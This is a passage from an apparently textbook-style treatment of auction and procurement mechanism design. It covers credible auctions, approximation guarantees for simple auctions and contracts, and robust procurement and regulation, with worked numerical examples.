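A seller may also be tempted to lie about the bids. If the two highest sealed bids in a second-price auction are 80 and 40, the seller can invent a bid of 79 and charge the winner almost twice as much. A buyer of work can likewise invent a low quote to pay the winner less. In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li called an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain from lies that no bidder could detect. They showed that no optimal auction can simultaneously be credible, make honest bidding a dominant strategy and collect all bids in a single sealed round.

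A seller can have any two of three properties: sealed bids, credibility and easy bidding. A first-price auction is sealed, and it is credible because winners know what they bid, but bidders must work out how far to shade their bids. An ascending auction is credible and easy to bid in but takes longer. With identical risk-neutral bidders and the right reserve price, both earn the same as Myerson's auction, so this kind of distrust affects the choice of format more than it affects revenue. The temptation to re-offer an unsold object does reduce revenue, unless the seller has a reputation to protect or can hand the sale to someone who will keep to the rules.

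### When cheaper suppliers do worse work

In the procurement auctions so far, the work was worth the same to the buyer whoever did it. But a supplier's cost may be low because it uses cheap materials or lacks skill. If the buyer cannot check quality, they will then tend to get the worst work from an auction.

Myerson's original model allows for a similar problem in sales. A bidder for a painting may know whether it is an old master or a copy, and the seller would want to keep it if they knew what the bidder knew. If learning that a bidder's value is v would raise the seller's own valuation by e(v), the virtual valuation becomes

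v − e(v) − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

If e(v) rises steeply enough, the virtual valuation falls as v rises, and the seller has to iron it.

Suppose each supplier's cost c is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the work is worth three times its cost to the buyer. The virtual cost is 2c, so the virtual surplus from hiring is 3c − 2c = c, and the buyer would most like to hire the supplier with the highest cost. But suppliers with lower costs would then exaggerate them, so the buyer has to iron the whole range, which means treating every supplier alike. The best mechanism is to pick any supplier and offer it 100. The supplier always accepts, and since the work is worth 150 on average, the buyer earns an average of 50.

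An auction that pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest cost earns the buyer only 33.3 with two suppliers and 9.1 with ten. The buyer earns less with ten because the added competition lowers the value of the work by more than it lowers the price.

The auction is still optimal if quality rises more slowly with cost. Suppose the work is worth 100 + 1.5c. The costlier supplier then creates more total surplus, 100 + 0.5c, but the buyer should choose the cheaper one because virtual surplus, 100 − 0.5c, falls with cost. With two suppliers, the buyer earns 83.3 from the auction and 75 from offering 100 to a supplier picked at random.

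In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (1995), Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent gave conditions under which an auction is optimal for this problem, and others under which the buyer should approach suppliers one at a time with take-it-or-leave-it offers. Their results assume that the buyer cannot make payment depend on quality. If the buyer can inspect the work on delivery, it can pay more for better work and no longer has to infer quality from the price.

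### Outside options that depend on the type

The standard model assumes that every agent has the same payoff from staying out, usually zero. But a supplier that is good at one job may also have better opportunities elsewhere. Suppose a job costs an able supplier 20 and a less able one 40. The able supplier could earn 50 elsewhere, and the less able one could earn 10. The able supplier will then accept no less than 70, and the less able one no less than 50. The less able supplier now has a reason to understate its cost to pass as the able one.

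If suppliers' outside earnings vary with their costs, the result changes little when the buyer only decides whether to hire, because the buyer can treat each supplier's cost plus its outside earnings as the type. The problem is harder when the buyer also chooses a quantity, because a supplier may be tempted to overstate its cost to justify a higher payment, or to understate it to claim better outside earnings. Tracy Lewis and David Sappington called these conflicting temptations "countervailing incentives" in a 1989 paper.

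The regulated firm from earlier is a simple example. Its efficient output is 8 units if its unit cost is 2, and 6 units if its unit cost is 4. Outside earnings have the same effect as a higher fixed cost, since the regulator must match what the firm gives up by taking part.

| Extra outside earnings of the lower-cost firm | Tempting lie at efficient prices | How the regulator may change output |
|---|---|---|
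| Less than 12 | The lower-cost firm claims a cost of 4 | Lower output for a reported cost of 4 |
| From 12 to 16 | None | No change |
| More than 16 | The higher-cost firm claims a cost of 2 | Higher output for a reported cost of 2 |

Suppose the difference in outside earnings is 18. A firm with a cost of 4 that claims a cost of 2 loses 2 on each of 8 units but receives 18 as compensation for outside earnings it does not have, so it gains 2. If the regulator requires 9 units from any firm that reports a cost of 2, the firm gains nothing by lying. If both costs are equally likely, requiring the ninth unit saves the regulator 1 on average and wastes only 0.25, because that unit is worth 1.5 to consumers and costs 2 to produce. The price is then 1, below the firm's unit cost of 2, whereas in Baron and Myerson's model the regulated price is never below cost.

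## Simpler auctions measured against the optimum

Myerson's auction for unequal bidders needs a separate virtual valuation for each bidder. Most sellers use something simpler, such as a single reserve price for everybody or a posted price. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much revenue these simpler methods can lose, and their answers depend on the benchmark they use.

### Four yardsticks

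- The first best is the whole surplus, which a seller could collect only by seeing every bidder's value.
- The Bayesian optimum is the revenue of Myerson's auction, the most a seller can expect when they know the distributions but not the values.
- The efficient auction's revenue is what a seller earns by always selling to the bidder with the highest value, as in a second-price auction without a reserve price.
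- The less informed seller's optimum is the best guarantee available to a seller who does not know the distributions.

Theorists sometimes use another benchmark because it is easier to calculate. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (Alaei, Hartline and colleagues, 2015) uses the "ex ante relaxation", in which the seller may sell more than one object as long as the average number sold is at most one. If two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, such a seller offers each of them a price of 1/2 and earns 1/2 on average, which is more than any real auction of a single object could earn from them.

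The table scores three ways of selling to these two bidders.

| Selling procedure | Revenue | Share of first best (2/3) | Share of ex ante relaxation (1/2) | Share of Bayesian optimum (5/12) | Share of efficient auction's revenue (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, no reserve | 0.333 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| One posted price of 0.577 | 0.385 | 58% | 77% | 92% | 115% |
| Second-price auction, reserve of 1/2 | 0.417 | 63% | 83% | 100% | 125% |

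The plain second-price auction collects half of the first best, but it earns 80% of the most a seller could earn without seeing the values. The rest of the gap to the first best is rents and lost sales that even the best auction cannot avoid.

A mechanism's competitive ratio is the share of a stated benchmark that it achieves in the worst case. Many papers give the reciprocal, so a "2.62-approximation" achieves at least 38% of the benchmark.

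### One more bidder or the best reserve price

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, compared a seller who runs the optimal auction for n bidders to one who has n + 1 bidders but can't set a reserve price. The seller with the extra bidder earns at least as much on average, provided that all the values are independent draws from the same regular distribution and every bidder values the object at least as much as the seller does.

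*Robustness in Mechanism Design* gives a short proof due to Kirkegaard. A seller with n + 1 bidders could run the optimal auction among the first n and, if nobody buys, give the object to the last bidder for free. This always disposes of the object and earns exactly as much as the optimal auction with n bidders. The best procedure that always disposes of the object gives it to the bidder with the highest virtual valuation, who under these conditions also has the highest value. The second-price auction does that, so with n + 1 bidders it earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n.

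| Bidders in the optimal auction | Revenue | Revenue with one more bidder and no reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.833 |

These figures are for values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The extra bidder does not always raise revenue. If the first bidder's value is above 1/2, a posted price of 1/2 earns 1/2, while an auction with a second bidder earns only 11/24 on average. For this reason, Bulow and Klemperer's proof compares virtual valuations instead of prices. If the highest virtual valuation among the first n bidders is positive, an extra bidder cannot lower the maximum. If it is negative, the optimal auction with n bidders earns nothing, while the maximum with the extra bidder is at least that bidder's own virtual valuation, which averages zero.

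The extra bidder must be serious. Comparing one bidder with two, Bulow and Klemperer calculate that the auction is better only if the second bidder wants the object at least 75% of the time.

Regularity also matters, because without it a seller can earn less by adding a bidder than by setting a good price. Suppose 99% of values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 1% evenly from 1 to 201. A seller with one bidder can charge 100.5 and earn 0.51 on average. With two bidders and no reserve price, the seller earns only 0.34 on average, because the bidders almost never both have high values.

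If bidders' values are correlated, a seller who can use side bets may extract the full surplus from n bidders, in which case side bets raise revenue more than an extra bidder would. Bulow and Klemperer show that adding a bidder still raises revenue more than choosing the best mechanism for n bidders if the correlation is positive in a suitable sense and the seller must use a standard mechanism, in which losers pay nothing.

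They applied the theorem to company takeovers. In 1993 Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom and granted Viacom share options and a $100 million break-up fee, knowing that another company, QVC, wanted to bid. The boards argued that excluding other bidders had secured a better price. The Delaware courts agreed with QVC that Paramount should have held an auction, and the theorem supports that decision.

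*Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* objects that the model leaves out how the seller attracts the extra bidder. Bidders often decide whether to compete based on what they expect to gain. Bulow and Klemperer (2009), in *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, studied a related problem with costly entry, comparing an auction with a process in which buyers decide one after another whether to enter. The sequential process is more efficient, but the auction usually earns more because early buyers in the sequential process can bid high to keep later ones out.

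The theorem is also useful to a seller who cannot recruit another bidder. It implies that a second-price auction with n bidders and no reserve price earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n − 1. A seller with n − 1 bidders could invent another, draw a random value for it and run the optimal auction for n. The seller would lose only the invented bidder's payments, which average 1/n of the total, so the optimal auction with n − 1 bidders earns at least 1 − 1/n of the optimum with n. The second-price auction with n bidders therefore earns at least that share too, which is 50% with two bidders and 90% with ten. When values are uniformly distributed, the actual shares are 80% and 99.99%.

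### Simple formats for unequal bidders

Hartline and Roughgarden (2009), in *Simple versus Optimal Mechanisms*, studied an auction with a separate reserve price for each bidder. The seller sets each reserve at the best price for selling to that bidder alone and discards anyone who bids below their own reserve. The highest remaining bidder wins and pays the greater of their own reserve and the next-highest remaining bid. This keeps the individual reserve prices of Myerson's auction but drops the handicaps. With one object and regular distributions, it earns at least half of the Bayesian optimum, according to *Simple, Optimal and Efficient Auctions*.

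Sellers on sites such as eBay have to set the same reserve price for every bidder. Hartline and Roughgarden proved that the best common reserve yields at least a quarter of the optimal revenue, and in some cases no more than half.

A common reserve price can lose about half of the optimal revenue. In one example, the first bidder always values the object at 1, and the second values it at v or more with probability 1/v, up to a maximum of 1,000. The seller does best by offering the object to the second bidder for 1,000, which earns 1 on average, and selling it to the first bidder for 1 if the second refuses. This earns almost 2 on average in total. With a common reserve above 1, the first bidder never buys, and the seller earns 1 on average from the second. With a reserve of 1 or less, the price is always 1.

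Alaei and colleagues raised the guarantee from 25% to 37%. They proved that even a single posted price, offered to everyone until somebody buys, earns at least 1/e of the ex ante relaxation, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. But in the example that proves this limit, the posted price earns about 45% of the Bayesian optimum, so part of the apparent loss comes from using the relaxation as the benchmark. In *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing*, Jin, Lu and colleagues (2018) then compared the posted price directly with Myerson's auction and found that the exact worst case is 38%.

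The exact guarantee for a common reserve price is still unknown, but *Beyond Regularity* (Feng and Jin, 2024) places it between 38% and 46%. The table compares these guarantees with the earlier example, in which A's value is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and B's from 10 to 30.

| Format | Share of the optimum in the worst regular case | Revenue from A and B | Share of the optimum from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
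| Bidder-specific reserves (5 for A, 15 for B) | 50% | 11.88 | 98% |
| One common reserve (15) | 38% to 46% | 11.25 | 93% |
| One posted price (15) | 38% | 11.25 | 93% |
| Second-price auction, no reserve | 0 | 5.00 | 41% |

The seller can also make offers one at a time. Offering the object to B for 16.25 and then, if B refuses, to A for 5 gives average revenue of 11.95, or 99% of the optimum.

The guarantees improve when all bidders' values come from the same distribution. If that distribution is regular, the best posted price earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. *Optimal Pricing For MHR and λ-Regular Distributions* (2018) proves that if the distribution's hazard rate never falls, this share approaches 100% as the number of bidders grows.

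When bidders' value distributions differ and are not regular, an auction with a common reserve or a single posted price may earn only 1/n of the optimum from n bidders. Feng and Jin point out that offering each bidder an individual price in turn still earns at least a fixed fraction of the optimum, whatever the distributions.

They also extend Bulow and Klemperer's theorem to unequal bidders. If the seller adds a copy of whichever existing bidder would help most, a second-price auction without a reserve price always earns at least as much as one with the best common reserve did before. Adding a second B to the example raises revenue to 16.67, above the old optimum of 12.08. In other cases, the extra bidder does not make up for treating all bidders alike, and the auction may earn no more than 64% of the Bayesian optimum.

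With several objects for sale, one extra bidder may not be enough. In Bulow and Klemperer's result, the simple auction needs K extra bidders to match the optimal sale of K identical objects to buyers who each want one. *Competition Complexity in Multi-Item Auctions* (2025) uses "competition complexity" for the number of extra bidders a simple auction needs to match the Bayesian optimum.

### When the seller does not know the distribution

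The plain second-price auction is the only format in the table that requires no knowledge of the distributions. The others require some, if only to set a price, so they are of little use to someone who has none. Robert Wilson, whom Myerson thanks for suggesting the optimal auction problem, became the best-known critic of this requirement. He objected in the 1980s that game theorists assume too much common knowledge, especially about people's beliefs about each other.

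Myerson had partly anticipated the objection. He noted that a seller who assumes the wrong density for bidders' values loses revenue, but bidders still have reason to report honestly. He also gave a "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning and an exception to honest reporting. Bidders may have reason to lie if they would revise their own values on learning what others know and the seller misjudges the size of those revisions.

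The cost of a wrong density depends on the direction of the error. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the seller gets the upper limit wrong:

| Upper limit the seller believes | Reserve price | Revenue | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.408 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.417 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.405 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 80% |

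A seller who underestimates the limit by half still gets half the benefit of a reserve price, but one who overestimates it by half gets no benefit. Any higher reserve is worse than having no reserve.

Hartline and Johnsen (2021), in *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms*, consider a seller who knows only that a single buyer's value lies between 1 and h. They show that the seller can guarantee at most 1/(1 + ln h) of what a seller who knew the distribution would earn, or about 18% when h is 100.

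The seller can achieve it by charging 1 with a probability of 18% and otherwise drawing a price between 1 and 100, with prices below and above 10 equally likely. A buyer with any value v then pays v/5.6 on average.

To see that no pricing rule can guarantee more, suppose the buyer's value is between 1 and 100, and the chance that it is at least v is 1/v. Every price from 1 to 100 then earns 1 on average. A seller who knew the value would charge exactly that and earn the average value, 5.6. So for at least one value, the uninformed seller gets no more than 18% of what the informed seller gets.

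Competition helps an uninformed seller a great deal, because each bid provides information about the other bidder's distribution. With two identical regular bidders, the second-price auction guarantees 50% of the Bayesian optimum without knowing the distribution. In 2015, Fu and others disproved a conjecture that no auction could guarantee more. Hartline and Johnsen report that the best guarantee among auctions that work the same way in any currency is about 52%, and they prove that no auction can guarantee more than 78%.

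These shares are measured against the Bayesian optimum. *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) instead uses the optimum for a seller who has only anonymous information, such as the distribution of the second-highest value, and does not know how individual bidders differ. A second-price auction with a suitable reserve price guarantees at least 59% of the highest revenue that any mechanism could guarantee with the same information. In the proof, the auction guarantees some amount P, and there is a case consistent with the seller's information in which no mechanism earns more than 1.71P.

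### Learning from past bids

Most sellers have records of earlier sales, so they know something about the distribution of buyers' values but not all of it. Even one past buyer's value is useful because it is a random draw from the distribution, and setting the price equal to such a draw earns at least half the optimum from one regular buyer.

The proof uses the revenue curve, which plots revenue against the probability of a sale. A price drawn from the distribution makes every probability of sale equally likely, so average revenue is the area under the curve. A regular distribution has a concave curve, which lies on or above the triangle formed by its peak and the two ends of the horizontal axis. The triangle's base is one and its height is the best revenue, so its area is half the best revenue. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 1/6, which is two thirds of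 the best revenue of 1/4.

This is also Bulow and Klemperer's theorem for n = 1. In a second-price auction with two bidders, each faces a price drawn from the other's distribution. Each therefore pays at least half the one-buyer optimum on average, so their combined expected payment is at least that optimum.

According to Feng and Jin, no deterministic rule based on one sample can guarantee more than half. They extend the rule to unequal bidders by setting the price at the highest value from one earlier auction. This earns at least half of what the best common reserve would earn and at least 19% of the Bayesian optimum. According to *Approximately Optimal*, the guarantee is 25% if the seller has one past value for each bidder and uses these as individual reserves.

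The seller needs many more samples to get close to the optimum. The table combines results from Hu and colleagues and from Feng and Jin. It shows how the number of samples needed per bidder grows as the permitted loss, a fraction ε of the target revenue, shrinks. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they describe growth rather than actual sample counts.

| Distributions | One buyer, best price | n unequal bidders, Myerson's auction | n unequal bidders, best common reserve |
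|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1/ε³ | n/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| Hazard rate never falls | 1/ε¹·⁵ | at most n/ε² | at most 1/ε² |

With one buyer whose value is drawn from a regular distribution, a seller needs about eight times as much data to halve the loss. About three times as much is enough if the distribution's hazard rate never falls. Regular distributions can have long tails, so a few very high values may account for much of the revenue.

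Myerson's auction needs more data per bidder as the number of unequal bidders, n, grows. Hu and colleagues explain why with a case in which a bidder wins only when their value is in the top 1/n of their distribution. The bidders come in two kinds that differ only in that top part, so only one record in n helps tell them apart. If the seller could ask a data provider for high values alone, most of the extra data would be unnecessary.

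A common reserve also avoids the burden, but its target is the best common-reserve auction, which may earn less than half of the Bayesian optimum. When bidders are alike, the seller can target the Bayesian optimum and still avoid the burden, because there is only one reserve price to learn and the amount of data required does not depend on the number of bidders.

### What a guarantee is worth to an ordinary seller

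A competitive ratio is a lower limit on revenue, not a forecast. The 38% for a posted price applies to a seller who has chosen the best price, which requires some knowledge of the distributions. Jin and colleagues found that revenue falls this low only as the number of bidders grows without limit and each one's chance of buying shrinks towards zero. A seller with two bidders like A and B is far from that case.

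A method with a better guarantee may earn less. If a buyer's value is spread evenly from 1 to 100, the random price with the 18% guarantee earns 9.0 on average. A fixed price of 50 earns 25.3, and any fixed price from 10 to 90 beats the random one. However, a fixed price of 50 would earn nothing if all values were below 50. The random price is sensible only for a seller who cannot rule out such cases. A seller with even a rough idea of the distribution would give up a lot of revenue by using it.

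The small losses in ordinary examples, such as the 2% to 7% with A and B, are a better argument for simple auctions than the bound from Alaei and colleagues. They argue that their bound justifies the wide use of common reserves and "buy-it-now" prices among unequal bidders, but a seller could still lose more than half of the possible revenue. The guarantees are more useful for showing what can go wrong, as when a common reserve set high to charge a rare rich buyer shuts out a reliable one.

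A seller with bidding records can check for such problems by estimating the distributions and calculating what each format would have earned. If Myerson's auction would have earned only slightly more, the difference may be smaller than the error in the estimates, and the seller would have little reason to impose handicaps that bidders may resent. Buyers of work can make the same comparison, although the guarantees for procurement are different.

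## Simpler procurement contracts measured against the optimum

When a supplier has a private innate cost and also chooses how hard to work, the buyer's optimal menu contains a different cost-sharing contract for every possible innate cost. The buyer can simplify this menu by offering just two contracts. If the buyer knows too little to design the full menu, they need a rule that works without the missing information. Economists have worked out guarantees for both cases, but they measure them differently.

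### A fixed price or reimbursement

The simplest menu lets the supplier choose between a fixed price and full reimbursement of its costs. *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation* (Rogerson, 2003) compares this menu with the optimal one when innate costs are uniformly distributed.

In the earlier example, innate costs are spread evenly from 40 to 60. The efficient effort cuts the bill by 20 and is as bad for the supplier as losing 10, so the net saving k is 10. Suppose the buyer offers a choice between a fixed price of 40 and reimbursement. A supplier with an innate cost of x can do the job at a total cost of x − 10, effort included, so it accepts the fixed price if x is below 50. Suppliers with higher innate costs choose reimbursement and make no effort. The buyer pays 40 half the time and an average of 55 otherwise, or 47.50 overall. Reimbursement alone costs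 50 on average and the optimal menu costs 46.67, so the two contracts secure three quarters of the possible saving (2.50 out of 3.33).

To see where the figure comes from, let s be the difference between a supplier's innate cost and the lowest possible one. With a uniform distribution, F/f equals s. If the buyer gets a cost reduction of y from this type, the saving compared with reimbursement, after allowing for the extra rent of cheaper types, is

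y − y²/4k − s·y/2k.

The optimal menu sets y = 2k − s, which saves (2k − s)²/4k on every type with s below 2k. A fixed price always leads to the full reduction of 2k, which saves k − s, so the buyer should set the price to attract only types with s below k. If the range of innate costs has a width Δ of at least 2k, the average savings are

optimal menu: (1/Δ)·∫₀²ᵏ (2k − s)²/4k ds = 2k²/(3Δ)

two contracts: (1/Δ)·∫₀ᵏ (k − s) ds = k²/(2Δ).

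The ratio is 3/4 for any such range. Widening the range adds only suppliers who would make no effort under either menu, so both savings shrink in proportion. The two contracts do better when the range is narrower. Chu and Sappington report a ratio of 86% when Δ equals k and more than 99% when Δ is a fifth of k. In both cases, the buyer sets a fixed price that every supplier accepts.

Rogerson measures simpler contracts against the saving that the optimal menu makes over reimbursement. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters in the example, and includes a menu in which a cost-sharing contract replaces the fixed price.

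| Contracts offered | Average payment | Saving over reimbursement | Share of the optimal menu's saving | Share of the first-best saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement only | 50.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of 40, or reimbursement | 47.50 | 2.50 | 75% | 25% |
| Fee of 31.11 plus a third of the bill, or reimbursement | 47.04 | 2.96 | 89% | 30% |
| Optimal menu | 46.67 | 3.33 | 100% | 33% |
| Buyer sees the innate cost | 40.00 | 10.00 | – | 100% |

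Measured by total spending, the buyer who offers a fixed price or reimbursement pays less than 2% more than the minimum.

### When most suppliers have high costs

Chu and Sappington tested Rogerson's pair of contracts on the family of distributions described earlier, F = (s/Δ)^δ. High costs become more common as δ rises, and δ = 1 is the uniform case. When the range is wide enough (Δ at least 2kδ), the pair achieves (δ + 2)/2^(δ+1) of the optimal menu's saving. The share is 91% when δ is 0.4, 50% when δ is 2 and only 19% when δ is 4.

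The reason is the effort that each menu induces. Suppose k is still 10, but innate costs run from 40 to 140 with δ = 4, and so average 120. The optimal menu gets some cost reduction from every supplier with an innate cost below 120. A fixed price cannot induce partial effort, because every supplier who accepts it makes the full effort. To attract a supplier with an innate cost of 120, the buyer would have to offer 110, and would then pay 110 to every supplier with a lower cost too. The best fixed price is 70, which only 2.6% of suppliers accept.

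A cost-sharing contract gives suppliers weaker incentives to cut costs but leaves less rent to low-cost suppliers, so the buyer can afford to offer terms that more suppliers accept. The best such contract in this example makes the supplier bear a third of its cost. A fifth of suppliers accept it, and each cuts its cost by 6.7.

| Innate cost | Suppliers with a lower cost | Cost reduction, optimal menu | Cost reduction, fixed price or reimbursement | Cost reduction, cost sharing or reimbursement |
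|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 17.5 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 70 | 0.8% | 12.5 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 90 | 6.3% | 7.5 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 110 | 24% | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 66% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cost-sharing pair induces far too little effort from the cheapest suppliers, but there are very few of them. The pair achieves 80% of the optimal menu's saving.

For wide ranges, Chu and Sappington show that the best cost-sharing contract combined with reimbursement secures a share of

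2·((δ + 1)/(δ + 2))^(δ+1).

This share is 89% in the uniform case and falls towards 2/e, or about 73.6%, as δ grows. Narrowing the range never lowers the share, so the pair always secures more than 73% within this family of distributions. Chu and Sappington also simulated bell-shaped distributions. In the hardest case in their tables, the fixed-price pair secured 25% of the optimal saving. The cost-sharing pair secured at least 84% in every case. When they made the range of costs ten times as wide, these figures fell to about 1% and 78%.

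The fixed-price pair achieves the smallest share of the optimal saving when no menu can save much. With innate costs from 40 to 140, the optimal menu saves only 0.27 on an average bill of 120, so a buyer who gets 19% of that saving loses 0.22. If the same distribution covered only 40 to 60, the optimal menu would save 6.42, and a fixed price of 50 would achieve 94% of that. A buyer facing a wide range of mostly high costs may therefore not care much which pair to offer.

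Both calculations assume that the buyer knows the distribution of innate costs and how suppliers respond to incentives. Chu and Sappington cite a more general result by Preston McAfee, who proved in 2002 that two well-chosen cost-sharing contracts secure at least half of the optimal surplus under fairly weak conditions.

### Not knowing how suppliers respond to incentives

A buyer that has always reimbursed its suppliers can learn the distribution of their innate costs from old bills, because those suppliers had no reason to make an effort to lower their costs. But the bills don't show what suppliers would do if they could keep part of any saving. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, studied a buyer in this position. He judged each menu of contracts by the buyer's expected payment under the effort costs that are worst for the buyer, and found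 that no menu does better than one that lets the supplier choose between a fixed price and reimbursement.

The running example suggests why. Suppose each unit of cost reduction takes effort worth 0.75, up to a limit of 40 units. The efficient effort still saves 10 net, so a supplier offered a fixed price of 40 accepts in the same cases as before, and the buyer still pays 47.50 on average. Under the contract that pays a fee of 31.11 plus a third of the bill, however, the supplier keeps only 0.67 of each unit it saves. This is less than the effort costs, so it makes no effort to cut costs. Suppliers with innate costs below 46.67 still take the contract because the fee more than covers their share of the bill. The buyer pays 50.74 on average, more than under simple reimbursement.

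A fixed price lets the supplier keep all cost savings, so the buyer needs to know only the net value of full effort to predict who will accept. To predict how a cost-sharing contract will perform, the buyer also needs to know how suppliers respond to partial incentives.

For some parameters, other schemes have the same worst case as the pair. Garrett shows that none of them clearly improves on it, because none has an expected payment that is never higher and sometimes lower. Simple contracts are usually justified as worth some loss, as they are for Rogerson's buyer, but Garrett's buyer has no better option by the worst-case standard. That standard is cautious, and a buyer with good evidence that suppliers respond smoothly to incentives would do better with cost sharing.

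*Payoff implications of incentive contracting* (Garrett 2021) assumes that an outside observer, rather than the buyer, doesn't know the supplier's effort costs. The buyer knows them and offers the optimal menu, while the observer knows only the distribution of innate costs. If that distribution is uniform, the observer can still be sure that the buyer gets at least half of the gains from introducing incentives. In the running example, the gains are split evenly, with the buyer saving 3.33 and the supplier earning an average rent of 3.33. Garrett was motivated by public anger at the profits of British utilities after privatisation, which led to a windfall tax. His result shows that large supplier rents don't necessarily mean the public gained little.

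### Paying a constant share of the buyer's value

A buyer of a new product may know nothing about how a supplier's costs are distributed. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Procurement without Priors*, showed that such a buyer can still secure a fixed fraction of the first best by paying the supplier a constant share of the delivered quantity's value to the buyer.

They assume that a quantity q is worth q^σ/σ to the buyer, where σ is between 0 and 1. The elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly quantity responds to price, is then 1/(1 − σ). If σ is 1/2, the elasticity is 2 and q units are worth 2√q. Suppose the buyer pays half of that value. A supplier with a unit cost of 1 chooses q to maximise √q − q, so it delivers a quarter of a unit. This is worth 1 to the buyer, who pays 0.5 and keeps a surplus of 0.5. In the first best, the supplier would deliver one unit, worth 2 at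 a cost of 1, for a total surplus of 1, so the buyer secures half of the available surplus. If the unit cost were 0.1, every quantity would be 100 times as large and every value, payment and total cost 10 times as large, so the buyer would still secure half.

In general, paying a share z secures

(1 − z)·z^(σ/(1−σ))/(1 − σ)

of the first best whatever the unit cost. A higher share persuades the supplier to deliver more but leaves the buyer with less of the value. The best compromise is z = σ, which secures σ^(σ/(1−σ)). This falls from 100% to 1/e, or 37%, as demand becomes more elastic.

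No other payment rule guarantees the buyer more. If the buyer paid a smaller share as the quantity rose, then at some quantity the supplier would earn less from an extra unit than under a constant share. A supplier with a matching unit cost would deliver less, and the buyer would fall short of the guarantee.

Virtual cost gives another proof. Suppose the buyer believes that unit costs are distributed from 0 to b according to F(c) = (c/b)^δ. Then F/f is c/δ, and the virtual cost is c·(δ + 1)/δ. At the optimal quantity, the value of an extra unit to the buyer equals this virtual cost. A supplier who receives a share δ/(δ + 1) of the value chooses the same quantity. For these beliefs, the Bayesian optimum is therefore a constant share minus a fixed fee, and the fee disappears as b tends to infinity. As δ falls towards σ/(1 − σ), the share approaches σ, and even this optimum secures no more than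 σ^(σ/(1−σ)) of the first best. A buyer who does not know the distribution therefore cannot guarantee a larger fraction.

The guarantee is weaker if the supplier's unit cost may rise with quantity. Suppose the buyer again pays half of 2√q, and the first unit costs the supplier nothing while each further unit costs 0.5. The supplier delivers one unit, from which the buyer gains 1. The efficient quantity is 4, which would create a surplus of 2.5, so the buyer gets only 40% of the efficient surplus. If the buyer instead pays 41% of its value, it is guaranteed 41% of the efficient surplus for every cost function in which the unit cost never falls.

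| Elasticity of demand | Share paid, constant unit cost | Guarantee | Share paid, unit cost may rise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 67% | 18% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% | 68% | 22% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% | 80% | 14% |
| Growing without limit | towards 100% | towards 37% | towards 100% | towards 0 |

These figures are not comparable with Rogerson's 75%, which is measured against the optimal menu rather than the first best. In the running example, his pair secures only a quarter of the first-best saving. A constant share secures a higher percentage when measured against the Bayesian optimum. If the elasticity is 2 and unit costs are uniform between 1 and 2, the optimal mechanism secures 79% of the first best, so a constant share of one half secures 63% of the optimum. Bergemann and colleagues also calculate a guarantee against the Bayesian optimum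 for a buyer who knows the distribution of costs but can only choose a constant share. With rising unit costs and an elasticity of 2, the guarantee is 46%.

When the unit cost is constant, the buyer and supplier together always get at least 2/e of the first-best surplus. Chu and Sappington's 2/e is instead the buyer's saving alone, as a share of the saving under the optimal menu.

The same method works for a seller who does not know what customers would pay. With quadratic costs, Mussa and Rosen's monopolist should price each version at twice its cost, which guarantees a profit of a quarter of the first-best surplus. In the earlier example with uniform tastes, this pricing earns half the profit of the optimal product line.

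In practice, the buyer mainly needs to be able to put a value on what it receives. A hospital buying standard supplies may be able to do this, but a government ordering a single bridge may find the bridge's value harder to estimate than its cost. The lack of fixed units of quantity is less of a problem, because Bergemann and colleagues extend a weaker form of the guarantee to other value and cost functions, as long as the surplus shows diminishing returns.

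### Minimising regret

A regulator could instead try to limit how much money it leaves on the table. Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, defined regret as the difference between what the regulator could have achieved with full information and what it actually achieves. With a weight of α on the firm's profit,

regret = surplus lost through inefficient output + (1 − α)·profit.

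The regulator knows only the highest value any consumer could place on the product, and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The firm knows its demand and its costs.

Suppose the highest possible value is 100 and the regulator cares only about consumers. If all consumers value the product at 100 and production is free, a price cap of 60 lets the firm earn 60 per consumer, which is the regulator's regret. A cap of 40 reduces the regret to 40. But if the firm has a fixed cost of just over 40 per consumer, it will not produce under a cap of 40, and almost 60 of surplus per consumer is lost. A cap of 50 balances the risk of excess profit against the risk of no production, and keeps regret to 50 or less. No other policy can guarantee less regret, even with taxes and subsidies, because every policy faces the same two risks.

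The cap is looser if the regulator also values profit. In general, it equals the highest consumer value divided by 2 − α, and the regulator combines it with a limited subsidy. When α is 1/2, the cap is 66.7 and the worst-case regret is 33.3. When α is 1, profit causes no regret, and the regulator only has to get the firm to produce the right amount. The subsidy then raises the firm's revenue to 100 for each unit sold, until the total subsidy reaches 20.6 per potential consumer, which is also the worst-case regret. Without that limit, the firm might produce units that cost more than they are worth.

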